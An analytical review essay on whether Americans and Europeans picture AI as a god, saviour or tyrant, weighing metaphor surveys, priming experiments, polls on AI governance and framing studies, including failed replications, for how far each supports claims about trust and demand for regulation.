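Cave and Dihal argue that fictional machines can influence how people develop and regulate real ones. In the University of Cambridge article, Dihal gives the example of a 100-page US Navy report that refers to the laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented as a storytelling device. The reference shows that the report's writers knew Asimov's stories, but they might have made the same recommendations without them.

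Randomised experiments can show whether the news articles they test change readers' views of AI or merely attract readers who already hold those views. The slower influence of fiction may remain disputed, because researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up watching robot films.

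## How people picture AI when researchers ask them

In a survey that ran from 2023 to 2024, only about 1% of Americans compared AI to a god when they could choose the comparison themselves. Far more people accept part of the saviour or tyrant image when a pollster describes it and asks for their view. Estimates of how common these images are therefore depend heavily on whether researchers let people answer in their own words or offer fixed answers.

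### Nearly twelve thousand metaphors

Myra Cheng and colleagues, at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, collected people's metaphors for AI for *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 Americans, about 1,000 a month, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked participants, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", told them there were no wrong answers, and had them complete a sentence that began "AI is like".

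After removing 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, among others, the team had 11,790 usable metaphors. (The removals they describe do not account for the whole drop. They write that technical problems stopped them collecting data in July 2023, yet they list 846 participants for that month, and leaving those people out would explain the difference almost exactly.)

Sorting the answers took both software and judgement:

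1. The team deleted words that nearly everybody used, such as "artificial intelligence". A language model then turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists.
2. Software compressed each list to 20 numbers and looked for dense groups of answers, with no preset number of groups. It found 50, which held about 80% of the answers.
3. The researchers discussed the 50 groups and merged those that shared an idea until 20 remained. For example, answers about stringing ideas together joined answers about a chef combining ingredients, under the label "synthesizer".
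4. They went back to the leftover answers and measured how close each one was to the centre of every group. An answer joined the nearest group if its cosine similarity to the centre was above 0.6. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.)

In the end, 10,629 answers were sorted into groups. The largest was "tool", with 1,233 answers about things like calculators and Swiss Army knives. "Brain" had 1,187 and "search engine" 1,029. "Genie", which also includes wizards and fortune tellers, had 498. "God" had 141 and "thief" had 57.

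People who pictured AI as a god seem to have been thinking mostly of its knowledge. One wrote that AI "knows everything", and another that it was as if AI were omnipresent. A third described a deity that can make informed decisions on a grand scale but lacks empathy and morality.

The wording of the question probably reduced the number of people who compared AI to a god. People asked to explain how AI *works* will tend to think of mechanisms, and in 2023 and 2024 many would have had a chatbot in mind. More people would probably compare AI to a god or a tyrant if asked what it might become. Each person also gave only one metaphor, so the response of someone who sees AI as a tool today but expects a god in twenty years counts only under "tool".

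### How many of the answers are god-like?

The god group's share is 141 ÷ 11,790, or 1.2%. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

which here gives about 1.0% to 1.4%. That range allows only for chance in who happened to take part. The choice of what to count makes a much bigger difference, as adding up the groups in different ways shows.

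| What counts as god-like | Answers | Share of all metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Gods only | 141 | 1.2% |
| Gods and folklore characters | 219 | 1.9% |
| Gods, folklore characters and genies | 717 | 6.1% |
| Gods, folklore characters, genies and robots | 1,603 | 13.6% |

The last row is too generous. Some people in the robot group mentioned the Terminator, but another was thinking of the machines that fill orders at Amazon. The 6% is a fair estimate of the share of people who compared AI to a supernatural or magical being. Whether a genie is god-like is debatable, because it has enormous power but obeys whoever holds the lamp. Its obedience makes it closer to the docile machine I. J. Good hoped for than to anything people worship.

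Counting attributes instead of names would give yet another result. Participants compared AI to a professor who "always has the answer", a friend who knows everything, however obscure, and an encyclopedia of all the information in the universe. These answers all credit AI with nearly complete knowledge, but none is in the god group. One answer in the god group calls "Godlike intelligence" the biggest threat to humanity besides nuclear proliferation. This warning is much like Ian Hogarth's and has little in common with calling a chatbot all-knowing.

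Sorting errors matter more for a small group than a large one. If 50 of the god answers belonged elsewhere, the god share would fall from 1.2% to 0.8%, a drop of about a third. Taking 50 answers out of "tool" would hardly change its share. The 95% interval does not account for this kind of error.

The saviour and the tyrant don't have their own groups. The "folklore" group includes both a fairy godmother who grants every wish and an Antichrist who begins as our friend and becomes "our overlord". The "genie" group includes a comparison with the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, in which AI ends up secretly controlling everything. To count saviours and tyrants, someone would have to read each answer and note whether AI rescues people, rules them, or helps other people to rule. Cheng and colleagues have put the answers online, so anyone could do this.

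If the sample accurately reflected the country, 1.2% would amount to about 3 million American adults. The researchers describe it as nationally representative, but by their own figures people aged 65 and over never made up more than 2.7% of a month's participants, though they are about a fifth of American adults. Around two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, also far above the national figure. Older Americans are more religious on average, so they might think of God more readily than the people in the sample, or be more reluctant to use the word for a machine.

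### A rising share, and a link with trust

The share of answers that pictured AI as a god grew over the period. Its correlation with time was about 0.65 (the paper gives 0.66 in one place and 0.64 in another), where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise. The correlation measures how steady the trend was, not how large, and a handful of people could change it because about a dozen answers a month pictured AI as a god.

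A change in who took part may also explain some of the rise. Non-white participants chose gods and genies significantly more often than white participants did. White people made up 74% of the sample in May 2023 and 63% in August 2024, so more participants could have chosen gods even if nobody had changed their mind.

In the same data, Americans were apparently coming to picture AI as friendlier and slightly less capable, which does not suggest growing awe. Cheng and colleagues scored each metaphor for warmth by comparing its numerical representation with those of words for friendliness and coldness, and scored competence the same way with words for ability and inability. Over the period, average warmth rose by 41% and average competence fell by 8%.

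The god group was among the four warmest, but the scores depend on vocabulary, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that people who call AI a god expect a kind one. One metaphor that counted as warm compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but may suddenly bite. A description of a god who knows everything and cares for nobody could also score as warm if it used pleasant words.

People who compared AI to a god trusted it more, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and were more willing to use it, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, than people who were similar in the other respects the researchers measured. People who compared AI to a genie were slightly less willing to use it, by 0.15 points, which is another reason to treat the two comparisons separately.

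Neither difference shows that the god image causes trust. Someone who already relies on AI may pick a flattering comparison for it, or enthusiasm for technology could explain both answers. The metaphor question also came before the questions about trust, so writing that AI is like a god could have influenced people's later answers in a way it would not in ordinary life. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot support causal conclusions.

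### Ratings of gods and reaction times

People might link AI with gods without saying so. Spatola and Urbanska found evidence of such links in both experiments they ran in France before ChatGPT existed.

In the first experiment, 76 psychology students answered ten questions each about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. Their average age was 19, and 63 were women. Spatola and Urbanska adapted the questions from a psychological scale of attitudes to God. Six were positive, such as whether the student could trust the entity to protect them, and four were about anger or disappointment, such as whether the student could see it as bad.

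Software then arranged the ratings in a tree by repeatedly joining the two most similar sets. It joined AI with robots first, then joined that pair with gods. Humans and animals were on a separate branch.

Students' attitudes to gods were linked to their attitudes to AI and robots mainly in the negative ratings. The link accounted for 43% of the variation in those ratings, but only 7% in the positive ones. Students who were angry or disappointed with gods tended to feel the same way about AI and robots. This fits the image of AI as a tyrant better than the image of AI as a saviour, which would have shown up in the positive ratings.

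Even so, a person can give gods and AI similar ratings for different reasons. An atheist student might distrust a god because they don't believe one exists, and distrust AI because they see it as only a program. It is less likely that some people simply rated everything harshly, because ratings of humans did not correlate with ratings of gods and machines.

The second experiment measured reaction times in 49 people, with an average age of 23. In each trial, a cue appeared on a screen for a quarter of a second, preceded and followed by a row of hash signs. Participants then saw a string of letters and pressed a key to say whether it was a real French word. The strings were 12 religious words, such as the French for "sanctuary", 12 neutral words and 24 invented ones. Each string appeared once after each of four cues, which referred to gods, artificial beings, natural beings or nothing relevant,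 for a total of 192 trials per person.

The method relies on people recognising a word faster when something related to it is already on their mind. After a cue about gods, participants recognised religious words 59 milliseconds faster than neutral words, and the advantage was the same after a cue about AI and robots. It was 8 milliseconds after a cue about humans and animals, and 2 milliseconds after an irrelevant cue.

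AI brought religious words to mind as effectively as gods did, a result surprising enough that it needs repeating with many more people. Spatola and Urbanska also meant the cues to work without people noticing them, but each cue appeared for a quarter of a second, which is long enough to read a word. Participants who read the cues could have worked out what the experiment was about.

People can also link two ideas without believing that they are alike. Seeing the word "salt" makes people quicker to recognise "pepper", although nobody confuses the two. Somebody who had read several articles mocking AI worship would probably link AI with religion as strongly as a member of Anthony Levandowski's church. Researchers can use reaction times to detect a connection that people would not mention to them, but not to tell whether it reflects belief, fear or ridicule. Cheng and colleagues' question has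 the opposite limits, since it records only what people are willing to write down.

Spatola and Urbanska suggest an alternative explanation, that their participants may have grouped gods and machines together simply because neither is "like me". The experiments couldn't test this because they included no other unnatural beings, such as ghosts or aliens. If participants also grouped ghosts with gods and AI, the likeness would have little to do with divinity.

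A group of 49 people can be enough to detect a mental link, but neither experiment shows how common it is among the public. The participants were young and French, and those in the first experiment all said they knew little about AI. Spatola and Urbanska expect the link to disappear among experts, who don't need religious ideas to understand a computer, but they did not test any.

### "Scary robots"

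*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a 2019 British survey that shows how much the form of a question matters, because the same people answered both open and closed questions. The researchers asked the open question first so that the options listed in the closed questions could not influence the answers. They asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 replied.

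About 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition, involving computers that do things like learning or making decisions. A quarter mentioned robots. Only 7.7% volunteered any anxiety, mostly in a word or two such as "creepy". Fourteen people mentioned fiction, including two who named *The Terminator*, though people don't always remember or admit where their picture of something comes from.

Cave and colleagues then gave a neutral definition of AI and showed everyone eight statements, based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about intelligent machines. Four of the statements resemble the saviour and tyrant images. In the table, "concerned" means the three lowest points on a ten-point scale and "excited" means the three highest. Likelihood ratings are grouped the same way.

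| AI might... | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely | Think it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| strengthen our military power | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |

In the survey, 45% were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people, but 7.7% of those who described AI had mentioned any worry unprompted. Neither figure is the true level of fear. In the open question, people only had to describe AI, and many who were frightened would describe a computer program without mentioning their fear. In the closed question, they were given a disturbing idea, which fewer than half had come across before, and only had to say how they felt about it.

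Cave and colleagues also described AI to respondents as a perfect friend, always ready to listen. This promise concerned 30% of them and excited only 11%. The researchers suggest that people could see the drawback behind the promise, and some respondents wrote that they worried about machines replacing humans.

Participants who felt unable to influence AI often explained that other people were in charge, naming companies, scientists and governments. One complained that governments were too weak to control "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". These answers are closer to a fear of people who rule through AI than to a fear of the machine, although 30% had said computers were likely to become more powerful than us.

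The British survey is now mainly of historical interest. A quarter of its answers mentioned robots. When Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for metaphors for AI after ChatGPT's release, 8% of the answers were in the robot group. People may have stopped picturing AI as something with a body and started picturing software they had used. But the surveys also differed in country and question, so the comparison is only suggestive.

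To test the question's effect more cleanly, a pollster could ask everyone what AI is most like, but give a random half of the sample a list of answers that included a tool, a brain, a genie and a god. Any difference between the halves in the share answering "a god" would then come from the list.

### Newer polls on gods, rulers and saviours

Recent polls come closer to asking about a god directly. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports that 65% of practising Christians in the United States and 79% of Protestant pastors are concerned about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God. These figures measure fear of idolatry, and people who worry that others might put AI in God's place are unlikely to do so themselves.

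Barna also found that 30% of 1,514 American adults thought spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Among millennials, the figure was 44%. The report's title somewhat overstates this finding. The survey compared AI with a pastor, not a god, and an atheist who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots on spiritual matters could agree that they are equally trustworthy.

This may be why a Pew Research Center survey seems to show the opposite. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73% of about 5,000 Americans wanted AI to play no part in religious advice. Some people probably think that AI's advice is no worse than a pastor's but still want it kept out of religion.

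How people use chatbots is weak evidence that they see them as deities. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 26% of people who use AI companions had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with one. A slightly larger share, 30%, had used one to think through legal matters, which does not imply that they saw it as a judge.

A few people do seem to sincerely hold religious beliefs about AI. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) cites the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who was willing to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA had a soul, and an OpenAI researcher's remark about developers who think that building AGI will literally cause a "rapture". But believing that a chatbot has a soul is different from believing it is a god, and RAND describes chatbots serving as deities as easy to imagine without measuring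 how often this happens. These anecdotes cannot show how common such beliefs are.

Support for AI as a ruler looks surprisingly high in one poll. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* describes a late 2025 survey of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market campaign group. The survey also found that 35% would give an advanced AI control of the largest militaries. The question about government, printed in The Washington Times (2025), asked whether, supposing AI continues to improve, people would "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an AI decide most public policy.

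Respondents could say yes to that because they admire AI or because they despise politicians. Heartland's spokesman favoured the second reason, saying that young voters think the current system is failing them. These voters would see a governing AI as a rescuer, so the poll mixes the image of AI as saviour with that of AI as ruler. Church Times reports that Pew's respondents, who were not all young and did not have to imagine a better AI, mostly rejected letting AI decide how to govern the country.

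Pollsters find more fear of a machine ruler than support for one, at least when they raise the subject. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. If the poll had asked only about survival, AI itself would have seemed to be their main fear.

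When Americans had to choose between a hopeful and a fearful view of AI, most chose the fearful one. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report offering them two opposing statements in May 2026. Only 36% agreed that AI would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks, while 64% agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them.

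The two answers add up to 100%, so people who thought both or neither had no way to say so. The statements also concern purpose, and a promise of purpose is harder to believe than a promise of convenience. In Britain in 2019, more people were excited than concerned about AI making daily life easier. Rainie and Anderson describe their sample in some places as American adults and in others as adult users of language models. If the second description is right, the result excludes everyone who doesn't use them.

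All these figures come from the United States, Britain or France, and Cave and colleagues warn against applying theirs to the rest of the world. They mention that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having AI as a friend. Spatola and Urbanska guess that the link between AI and gods would be stronger in Japan, where traditional belief allows spirits to live in objects, but have not tested this.

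Comparing AI to a god could mean something different in a tradition with many gods, some of them minor and fallible. Likening AI to one of those gods is a smaller claim than likening it to the single, all-powerful God of Christianity. Cheng and colleagues' question would suit a study of people from such a tradition because it does not mention gods. When classifying the answers, though, researchers would find it hard to decide whether to group a household spirit with gods or with genies.

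## Whether seeing AI as god-like makes people trust it

If people think AI is infallible, they may follow its advice without checking it and see little reason for anyone to oversee it. This would happen only if seeing AI as god-like made people trust it more, that trust led them to defer to it, and their deference weakened the demand for oversight. Cheng and colleagues' survey of metaphors provides evidence only about trust. Americans who compared AI to a god trusted it slightly more than others did, but the survey could not establish why.

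### How a "technocratic theocracy" would come about

Uyar starts from a superintelligence that has earned its reputation, for instance by ending a famine or a pandemic. He then expects four developments:

1. People come to believe that the system is always right, so they give it more power. As its abilities grow, so does the belief.
2. People follow its decisions out of respect for authority, much as a dictator's supporters may back policies they do not understand.
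3. Politicians hand it the hardest choices, including those about life and death, to avoid answering for them.
4. After relying on it for long enough, people lose the skill of making decisions for themselves.

Uyar calls the result a theocracy because the machine would provide knowledge about the future without an explanation, like a god who sends down a holy book. He calls it technocratic because scientists and engineers would stand between the machine and everyone else. He adds that whoever controls the system could gain disproportionate power.

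All four steps are empirical claims, but Uyar has no data on any of them. He argues from myths in which people revered the gods they credited with healing and good harvests, and concludes that people would not question a "feeding god". But believers do question the gods they depend on. Much of the Book of Job, for example, is a complaint about God's justice.

His starting point, a superintelligence that has already saved the world, is a forecast that psychologists can't test. The first two steps are easier to study, because researchers can describe a very capable machine to people and see how they respond. Studying the third would require officials as participants, and studying the fourth would take years.

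Uyar proposes teaching critical thinking, preventing a monopoly on the technology, and perhaps a global law against using AI in political decisions unless the AI is completely transparent and explainable. He doubts these measures would be enough. The transparency rule would serve a purpose even if nobody thought of AI as a god, since citizens may want explanations of decisions made with any system that helps govern them.

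### What people infer from superhuman intelligence

The experiments that come closest to testing the first step describe AI as superhuman but don't mention gods. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports several such pilot studies. In one, 331 British adults each read one of two randomly assigned texts. One text said experts predict that AI will become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and the other said AI could never become smart in the way people are.

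In another pilot, 374 British adults read about a fictional AI system called OmegaAI. In half the stories, it identified a promising vaccine within minutes, which impressed independent experts. In the rest, it produced biological nonsense. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | AI will never match people | AI will surpass people | OmegaAI fails | OmegaAI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
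| Intelligence | 4.21 | 6.13 | 3.60 | 5.42 |
| Morality | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.65 |
| Trust | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Danger | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |

People who read that AI would surpass humans trusted it more, by 0.40 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers). They also thought it more dangerous, by 0.70. A person who finds AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous could easily want more oversight, but the questionnaire had no question about that.

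The ratings of morality are more worrying. Myers and Everett contrast them with the orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that a more intelligent machine need not be more moral. Participants tended to infer morality from intelligence. In a third pilot, 185 people rated OmegaAI before and after reading that it had rapidly become "super intelligent", and their rating of its morality rose from 3.22 to 3.46. This is still far from faith in a benevolent god, since even people who had read that AI would surpass humans expected it to be less moral than the average person (−1.16 on a scale from −3 to 3).

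The vaccine story raised trust much more, by 1.13 standard deviations, but the evidence was too weak to show whether it changed people's sense of danger. Uyar would expect the rise in trust, since in his account people trust the machine because of what it has done for them. However, part of the gap must come from the other story, in which OmegaAI invents proteins that do not exist, giving people an ordinary reason to distrust it. Trusting a system that independent experts have tested is also not blind faith, and average trust after the vaccine story was only a little above the middle of the scale.

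### Reminders of God

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. When people were thinking about God, they relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider an AI's. The choices ranged from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures.

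Under the proposed mechanism, thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them how fallible humans are. They then rely less on human advisers and become more open to AI as the alternative. This has little to do with any likeness between AI and God. Karataş and Cutright also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and their data did not support that explanation.

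According to *Research suggests thinking about God makes people more likely to trust AI* (2023), Cutright suggested that companies could use "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind" to make customers more open to AI's recommendations.

They would probably be wasting their money. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found no effect statistically different from zero in any of them. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five, in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. Even a correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation in people's answers (0.03 squared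 is 0.0009).

In *Reply to Moore et al* (Karataş and Cutright, 2024), the original researchers propose that the effect might appear in some samples and not others because of whether participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Both are reasonable guesses. For example, if half the participants hardly thought about God, the average effect would shrink.

But the first guess is hard to check afterwards, because people who follow instructions carefully differ in other ways from people who don't. Analysing only the careful ones gives up some of the protection of random assignment. The second would be easier to test, by measuring attitudes to AI before the experiment and predicting who should respond. Moore and colleagues say they cannot identify why the effects failed to appear, and that any conditions that would explain this must be "well hidden".

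Moore and colleagues repeated only the five online experiments of the original eight, so the other three have not had the same test. The original paper also used data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on their use of robo-advisers, programs that give investment advice. The replication does not affect those data, but they are not experimental, and people who differ in religion also differ in income, age and access to banks. The effect may still exist under some conditions, but there is now little reason to expect it in an ordinary online setting.

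*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two studies in Japan that supported only part of the proposed chain. Participants, 168 in one study and 120 in the other, wrote about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God made them feel smaller, but it did not change their view of human imperfection or their preference for AI, which the researchers measured with AI-generated art and investment decisions. The samples were small enough to miss a modest effect, and the researchers think that Japanese ideas of a more intimate, less absolute divinity may explain the difference.

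Other research on reminders of God has also been difficult to replicate. Nine studies published in 2015 all found that such reminders encourage people to take risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two replications, with 1,104 participants in total, in which the effect did not appear.

### Thinking about God is not the same as calling AI a god

Even if all eight experiments had held up, they would provide little evidence about god-like framing. Participants thought about God and then chose between human and machine advice, but nobody told them that the machine was like a god. A devout Christian might feel humble after thinking about God and accept a computer's choice of film, yet recoil from the same computer if someone called it divine, for the reasons religious leaders give when they condemn idolatry. Because the experiments did not test this framing, the failed replication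 also does not show that calling AI a god has no effect.

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI lowered participants' religious conviction. The researchers also wanted to know whether people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. They asked about this indirectly, because prompting participants to think of AI as god-like might have interfered with their answers about religious conviction.

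A direct test would be to give everyone the same AI adviser and vary only how it is described. One group would read that it is god-like, another that it is more capable than any expert, and a third that it is a computer program. The adviser would then make some obvious mistakes. If Uyar's fear is right, people in the first group would follow the mistaken advice more often than the others and be less likely to want a human to check it. The second group is needed to separate the effect of calling the AI god-like from the effect of calling it highly capable.

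### Religious people as users and as voters

Religious Americans seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other Americans. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and another 347 that September. People who prayed and attended services more often also tended to ask chatbots for moral advice more often, with a correlation of 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, links more frequent religious practice with greater trust in AI.

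Zheng and colleagues tested several explanations together for the link between being religious and asking chatbots for moral advice. The main one was that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general, including from sources unrelated to AI or religion. They estimate that this habit accounted for about 72% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities, which people might hold if they transferred their reverence to AI, accounted for a little over a fifth in each.

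A general tendency to defer to authority, which the researchers measured in the second survey, explained almost none of the link. In that survey, religious practice also no longer clearly predicted seeing chatbots as authorities once the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. All the answers came from the same people at one time, so the estimates cannot show cause and effect. They fit better with religious people treating AI as one more adviser than with people putting it in God's place.

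People can also ask an AI for advice without obeying it. Across the three experiments in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, people's reactions to an AI's verdict depended about as much on whether it matched their own moral and political values as on their general attitude to AI. Someone who thought the AI was infallible would have accepted its verdict whether or not it matched their values.

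*Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study in which participants faced an ethical military decision with advice from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote that a computer program "does not know moral correctness". None described following its advice blindly. But people may follow advice more than they notice or admit, and today's robot advisers lack the record of success that Uyar's superintelligence would have.

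Weak evidence on regulation points away from the worry that seeing AI as god-like makes people trust it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI systems that could have experiences of their own, such as pleasure and pain. Among the public, more religious people were more supportive of regulating such systems now and of banning them. But among AI researchers, the more religious were more likely to agree that governments should encourage their development.

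The two groups may really differ, since a religious person who has chosen a career in AI is unlikely to be typical of believers. The difference could also be due to chance. Dreksler and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. They compared 14 statements about governance, risks and benefits with five personal characteristics in each group. Of those 70 results, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

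A machine that can suffer is also different from one with god-like power, and a believer may oppose building a machine that can suffer because they think only God should create minds. Still, if religious Americans both consult chatbots more and want stricter rules for some kinds of AI, then people can trust AI as an adviser and still want oversight.

### Letting AI govern

In a poll by Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a large minority of young voters said they would hand most lawmakers' power to an AI. This poll comes closest to measuring whether people want Uyar's theocracy.

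Heartland's explanation, frustration with the current system, partly resembles the mechanism Karataş and Cutright proposed. In both, people turn to AI because they think poorly of humans, whether or not they see it as divine. Hope for a benevolent AI ruler could therefore rise after a political scandal even if people's beliefs about AI stayed the same.

The theocracy is frightening because nobody can overrule the machine, and the poll's question leaves that out. A voter might welcome an AI that drafts most laws as long as an elected parliament could reject the laws or switch the AI off. To find out which supporters would accept an AI that nobody can overrule, a pollster could also ask them whether people should be able to reverse an AI decision that most people think is wrong. Those who said no would come close to treating the AI as infallible.

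## Whether hopeful and fearful descriptions change support for AI and its regulation

People randomly assigned to read a hopeful text about AI usually end up with different opinions from those assigned a fearful one, but the difference is seldom large. The texts tend to change what people think of AI more than what they want governments to do about it. Most of the texts describe ordinary benefits and harms, such as better medicine or lost jobs, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about the effects of describing AI as god-like.

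### From one sentence to a whole article

In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested one-sentence descriptions of AI on 1,936 American adults (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems" (the "social progress" sentence). Another also read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" sentence). A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

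The researchers combined three answers into a score from 0 to 4, covering support for developing AI, support for public funding of AI research, and opposition to a ban. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the fearful one. The gap was small (0.17 standard deviations), and neither average differed clearly from the 2.50 among people who read only the definition.

Bingaman and colleagues also assigned pictures at random. Some people saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, some saw real household robots, and some saw menacing film AIs, including a Terminator and the logo of Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The rest saw no picture. The pictures alone had no clear effect.

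The pictures did affect support in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the fearful one. This gap overstates the effect, because the design had 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, and chance alone would make the highest and lowest of 16 such averages differ by roughly 0.3 points.

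These results are now mainly of historical interest because nobody in the sample had used ChatGPT. The same journal, *Science Communication*, published a stronger test in 2025. In May 2024, 829 Americans read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, while 877 read one of similar length about its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another 1,330 people read only a definition of AI.

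On a seven-point scale, the article about benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points and the article about risks lowered it by 0.67, a gap of 0.91 points, or 15% of the scale's length. In 2020, the gap between readers of the hopeful and fearful sentences was less than 5% of the scale. A full article with several concrete examples seems to persuade people better than one vague sentence, although the two experiments also differed in year, sample and questions.

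Part of the larger effect may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but set no minimum time for people who read only a definition. The remaining article readers were probably more patient than the comparison group, which makes random assignment less effective at keeping the groups comparable. The paper also reports identical figures for support for AI development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

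### Liking AI less and wanting more rules

Support for AI and support for regulating it are separate outcomes, and a researcher who measures only one cannot infer the other. Someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to regulate it, as most people do with medicines. Someone who dislikes AI may still oppose regulation because they distrust the government even more. Bingaman and colleagues asked about a ban but not about regulation.

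The 2024 experiment asked people about their support for AI development and how important they considered federal regulation. The article on risks raised the importance they gave to regulation by 0.21 points and lowered their support for development by about three times as much. The article on benefits made people more favorable toward AI but had no clear effect on their views of regulation. If this holds more widely, companies that advertise AI's benefits may win customers without weakening public demand for regulation.

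Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used political speech instead of news. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and mentioned both possibilities. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

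Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But "intervene" could also mean adopting policies that promote AI, as the optimistic politician promised to do, so a reader who wanted subsidies for AI companies could truthfully say yes.

Battiston and colleagues also asked about particular policies and found that all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, though the evidence for this was borderline. The optimistic statement seems to have slightly increased support for this kind of intervention while slightly reducing support for intervention in general. Simply reading a politician's views on AI may have prompted people to select more policies.

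In a third experiment, on the environment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. One group read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Another read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from the news, but the source made almost no difference.

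Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. People who read the positive text became 20.5 points more hopeful about AI's effect on the environment, while those who read the negative text became 29.4 points less hopeful. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, rising 5.4 points after the negative text and falling 4.2 points after the positive one.

The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but the evidence for that is weak. If the message had no effect, a fall of 4.2 points or more would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Brodeur and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. This is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but under the more common two-sided test, even the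 effect of the negative text would narrowly miss the threshold.

| Experiment | Question about policy | After the hopeful text | After the fearful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 2024 | How important is federal regulation of AI? (1 to 7) | No clear change | +0.21 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | Should politicians intervene? (yes or no) | −2.6 percentage points | +6.7 percentage points |
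| Brodeur and colleagues | Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? (−100 to 100) | −4.2 points, possibly chance | +5.4 points |

In all three experiments, the fearful text changed views on policy more than the hopeful one did. The changes after the fearful texts were small, about 3% of the scale's length in the two experiments that used scales. Many participants already wanted rules before they read anything, which may be one reason the texts did not change their views more.

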